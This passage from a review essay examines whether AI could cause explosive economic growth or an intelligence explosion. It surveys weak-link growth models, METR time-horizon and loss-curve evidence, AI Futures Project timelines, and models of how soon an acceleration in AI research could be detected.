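| Makes design ten times as fast | 50 | 91 |
| All the design | 50 | 100 |
| All the design and half the building | 100 | 200 |
| All the design and 90% of the building | 500 | 1,000 |
| All the design and 99% of the building | 5,000 | 10,000 |

However good AI gets at design, it can at most double output, and only if designers learn to build. Most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the building work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that the same is true of whole economies, where growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

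Real tasks can usually replace each other a little. The ease of substitution, σ, is 0 in the furniture example, and at 1 or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for the US economy. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of output, while the output of every other task stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

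(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks automated | Share of output (s) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At σ = 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by less than 20%. But this calculation assumes displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved to manual work and were as good at it as existing manual workers, the gain from automating cognitive work would be nearly 50%. The results also depend heavily on σ, especially when machines can do almost everything. Economists can estimate σ only from past automation, when people still did many of the tasks.

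Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They calibrate the model to US history since 1950 and estimate that the automated share of tasks rose from 33% to 81% over that period. They got these shares by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation, which they call a "heroic measurement". Several of their historical results weaken considerably if automation happened half as fast as they estimate.

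In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines keep improving as they have in US business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year in 2020 to only 2.5% by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

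In the slow scenario, growth over the first 75 years looks almost the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task, so growth data from those years couldn't show whether an explosion was coming. Jones and Tonetti treat the two scenarios as extremes, but both scenarios assume that automation proceeds at a pace seen in some past industry. An AI that learned most remaining jobs within a few years would be outside that range.

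*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement about AI and growth largely to economists' belief in weak links. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual task, while most economists don't. These explanations are compatible, because a task is a weak link only while machines can't do it well. But general intelligence alone would not remove every weak link, since many tasks also require physical work.

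Machines may also need practical experience to learn the remaining tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which work produces data, data improves automation, and automated work produces more data. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, for example, and took ten years to reach 10%, it would take another 90 years to reach 1%. If the economy can keep adding machines, weak links delay an explosion in the model but don't prevent it. Growth still becomes infinite at a finite date, even when extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

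### Small gains so far

Estimates of AI's effect on growth over the next decade are far below the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's assumptions and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, these figures would make productivity about 1% and 7% higher.

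Acemoglu's estimate provides little evidence about the feedback loops because it leaves out any large effect of AI on scientific research, which Acemoglu considers unlikely within ten years. O'Neill and colleagues add that the low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4, not future ones. These estimates are more useful for judging what existing AI could do as more firms adopt it.

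The effects on the US economy have been small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. These are increases in the level of output, not its yearly growth rate. The first figure is low because the US imports most of the equipment. The effect on world output could be larger, because imported chips count towards the output of the countries that make them.

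Furman's figures cover only the effects of extra spending on the machines, but the loop also requires those machines to raise output per worker. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, similarly find that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

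Trammell and Korinek agree that the data show no sign of the shift they describe, but warn that economic statistics would give little notice of an explosion that began in research. That is a good reason not to rely on GDP alone, but it also means that economic statistics can't yet support the explosive models.

Science may give earlier evidence, because AI is already changing research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts a wave of AI-generated ideas and calls their validation the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. This is a forecast from a company that builds such systems, not a measurement of how many ideas are waiting to be tested.

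If testing is a weak link, we would expect a bottleneck in validation. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if AI made reasoning and analysis abundant, the main limits on science would be choosing what to study, getting physical evidence and checking results. Progress could speed up much more in mathematics and parts of computer science, where AI can propose, carry out and check work entirely on computers. A new drug or battery still has to work outside the computer. AI could help by running laboratories or by picking hypotheses that are more likely to be right, but producing more hypotheses would only leave more of them waiting to be tested.

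## Forecasting takeoff from history and from current data

GDP figures would give little warning of a takeoff that began in AI research, so forecasters use the long-run record of economic growth or measurements of AI itself. The historical record makes another large acceleration plausible, but forecasters can't use it to predict when one would happen. Recent measurements show that AI progress has sped up, but not yet how much of the speed-up comes from AI helping to build AI and how much from new training methods and bigger computers.

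### What history can support

The simplest way to forecast from history is to use a base rate. Growth has jumped twice in the last 12,000 years, with farming and with industry. One jump every 6,000 years implies less than a 2% chance of another in any given century. But in Hanson's account, hunting and farming each lasted for about eight doublings of output. At 3% growth, the world economy doubles about four times a century, so counting by doublings instead of years raises the chance to roughly 40%. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right. They make it hard to dismiss another jump as unprecedented, but they are no reason to expect AI to cause it.

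Forecasters can also extend a fitted curve, as Roodman does to get a median date of 2047 for infinite output. This uses more of the data, but it assumes that the causes of the past pattern still operate. The demographic transition removed one of the links that made growth accelerate, and recent output has fallen short of the curve. The extrapolation therefore supports only the conditional claim that if AI restored the link, much faster growth would continue an old pattern.

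History is probably most useful for testing models of how ideas are produced. For example, Kremer's comparison of lands cut off by the sea is evidence that larger populations invent more, whatever the exact shape of the growth curve. If AI can do research, more AI could produce more ideas through the same mechanism. The models' parameters transfer less easily, because β varies so much between technologies that a value fitted to farming societies is a poor guide to AI software. To use the models for AI, forecasters need current data on how fast research inputs are growing and how much progress they produce.

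### Slow takeoff is still fast

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a definition of takeoff speed that uses only world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth averaging about 19% a year for four years, roughly six times the recent rate.

Hyperbolic growth can easily meet this definition. With a feedback exponent of 1.55, close to Roodman's estimate, the four-year doubling would end about five and a half years before the first one-year doubling began. The singularity would come about three years after the start of that one-year doubling. Takeoff would be fast if output were still growing at an ordinary rate when AI became able to run most of the economy, and then doubled within months.

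The definition is easy to check against statistics, but economic output may lag far behind progress in AI research. A company could automate its own research in a year when the world economy grew 3%. Forecasters who care about that possibility need measures of what AI systems can do.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes how METR timed human experts. METR paid them extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3, released in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

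It has since grown faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

The measure becomes unreliable when a system can do nearly all the tasks. METR fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If that length is beyond the longest tasks, a few results can change it greatly. Suppose the 20 longest tasks each take eight hours and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A system that completes 16 of them has a horizon of 32 hours, compared with 72 hours for one that completes 18 and 152 hours for one that completes 19. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) lists a METR update of 20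 November whose title describes AI research capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The earlier acceleration is better established because it appears in other measures too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves, including a hyperbola, by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

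This looks more like a switch to a faster trend than continuous acceleration, and it doesn't require feedback. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which at first used little of their computing power, so they could increase the amount it used much faster than they increased their total computing power. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of that total.

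### The break in OpenAI's loss record

A language model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, tested on a sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

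Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two joined straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each equal reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so steady growth in computing power would have produced a slowdown.

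The ratio is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, so it was falling at least half as fast as it has recently. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from training done after pretraining.

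In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that the break is mostly OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. This explains the timing without assuming that AI helped. It also implies that the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

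Measurement problems could contribute too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and its published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer and harder to predict, the change would have made the slow period look slower than it was. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. These problems cast more doubt on the factor of seven than on the recent fall.

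Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given loss has improved about half as fast as the capability of the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%.

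Loss can also fall faster without measured capability speeding up, so a sevenfold change in the slope of loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Two broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

### Feedback or more inputs

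Evidence of feedback would have to link faster progress to research done by AI, after accounting for growth in staff, computing power and data. The loss record alone can't establish that link. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, but this forecast doesn't explain the break in 2026.

OpenAI's September 2026 figures on its own research measure part of the loop. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Researchers also ran more experiments and gave agents more complex tasks. But a day of agent running time may be worth much more or much less than a day of human work.

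Ho and Whitfill's moderate case gives computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. With those weights, if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, research labour would be 4.1 times as large and research output would rise by 60%. If it were worth a tenth as much, output would rise by 9%. OpenAI notes that more computing power contributed to the increase in activity, and that people still steer the work.

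METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence. METR estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links to see what this implies:

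1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson finds strong new evidence for the link from capability to labour. Quality-adjusted labour rose much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress in capability scores. The evidence on computing power is weaker. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but the need to run experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace. The link from effort to capability looks only slightly stronger, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

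Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought, but "could still go either way". That seems fair if METR's estimate is right. But the 80% figure is a guess, and METR redacted some details behind its analysis, so outsiders can't fully check it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers another explanation for why Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. The speed-up could come from large-scale reinforcement learning that arrived a year later than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

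More data could distinguish between these explanations. A new training method would change the slope once, while feedback with r above 1 would keep increasing it. The data since Anthropic's speed-up are too sparse to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses measurements like these to predict when AI will automate research. Its model tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

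Small changes in judgement can change the results substantially. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the forecasters had come to see the horizon as a weak basis for the model, because it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, four doublings of the extra 0.5 would raise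 uplift to 9. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favours revenue because it is the hardest benchmark to game. Revenue also pays for more computing power, so revenue and AI progress can grow together even if AI does no research.

The November update is far more aggressive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

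The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they interpret as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Their table of methods, simplified here, gives these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
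| Extend the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date, but it now uses a speed-up that it had not predicted. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match the speed-up therefore relies on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. The forecast becomes later when they also require the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

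Several of the methods also depend on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, much of the reason for the update disappears.

The group's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Other forecasters have underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher writing in Planned Obsolescence, describes forecasts for software engineering in 2026 that looked much too conservative after about a month.

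### When progress comes in random steps

A smooth model of an intelligence explosion gives a single date, but discoveries arrive at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues study a version in which each idea multiplies AI capability A by 1 + h, and ideas arrive at random with an average rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As in the smooth model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so randomness affects only its timing.

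For illustration, they use Chan and colleagues' central exponents and starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth model then becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With random steps, the date depends on how large each improvement is:

| Gain from each idea | Average months to explosion | Range covering 90% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
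| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

If progress consists of many small ideas, lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out. If it comes in doublings, the first few waits matter a great deal. The waits average 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on, adding up to 19 months, but a slow first idea can delay everything after it.

Waiting for more data doesn't make the forecast more precise in relative terms. With doublings, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 5% chance that the actual time left is less than 2.1 times the expected doubling time. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. It has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late.

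These figures assume that the exponents are known. To show the effect of uncertainty, Li and colleagues use a range for r of about 0.73 to 2.09, which puts the chance that r is above 1 at 74%. If it is, the median wait for an explosion in the smooth model is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. An explosion is certain in this case, but the average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 lead to extremely late dates, so a forecast that reported only the average would be useless.

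A fixed delay before new AI can be deployed rules out an explosion in their model, in line with Ord's theorem. The research workforce during each delay is already determined when the delay begins, so it can produce only a finite gain before the next one. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and growth at the model's long-run pace, a system that has improved 100-fold would reach a 10,000-fold improvement about 6.4 months later and a 100-million-fold improvement after another 6.4 months.

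Diverting research effort can also prevent the explosion, but only if the diverted share keeps growing. In the smooth model, moving a constant share of AI researchers to safety or other work only delays the explosion. Growth becomes exponential if the share rises to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start, to 85% when it is a thousand times as capable, and keeps rising in the same pattern. Even then, safety research can fall behind the exponentially growing capability.

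### How soon acceleration could be detected

Li and colleagues then ask how many ideas an observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. To make the test as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the initial rate of ideas and exactly how much each idea would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. The observer records the waiting times between ideas, decides once, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way.

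Let ℓ be the rise in the logarithm of the idea rate after each idea. After k ideas, the two hypotheses differ by kℓ on this scale, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n ideas gives about ℓ²n³/3. The total has to reach a fixed level, so for small steps the number of ideas needed is about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

If each idea is half as large, the observer therefore needs about 1.6 times as many ideas to decide. But at the same pace of progress, these smaller ideas arrive twice as often, so the observer decides sooner.

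| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average months until detection | Average months left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With 1% improvements, the observer detects acceleration when AI is about 3.6 times as capable as at the start and progress is about 1.7 times as fast. With doublings, the observer doesn't detect it until AI is 512 times as capable and progress is about 11 times as fast.

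Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts of AI development. A real observer would also find it harder to detect a speed-up. If the initial rate were unknown, the test would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved this. If the size of the possible speed-up were unknown too, no fixed number of ideas would be enough to detect every case, because a slight enough acceleration would look like steady growth.

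People outside an AI company also can't see each useful idea as it arrives. They see manuscripts, experiments and model releases, some of which combine many ideas or turn out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Its loss record covers only 13 models, and nobody outside the company knows how many separate improvements went into each one.
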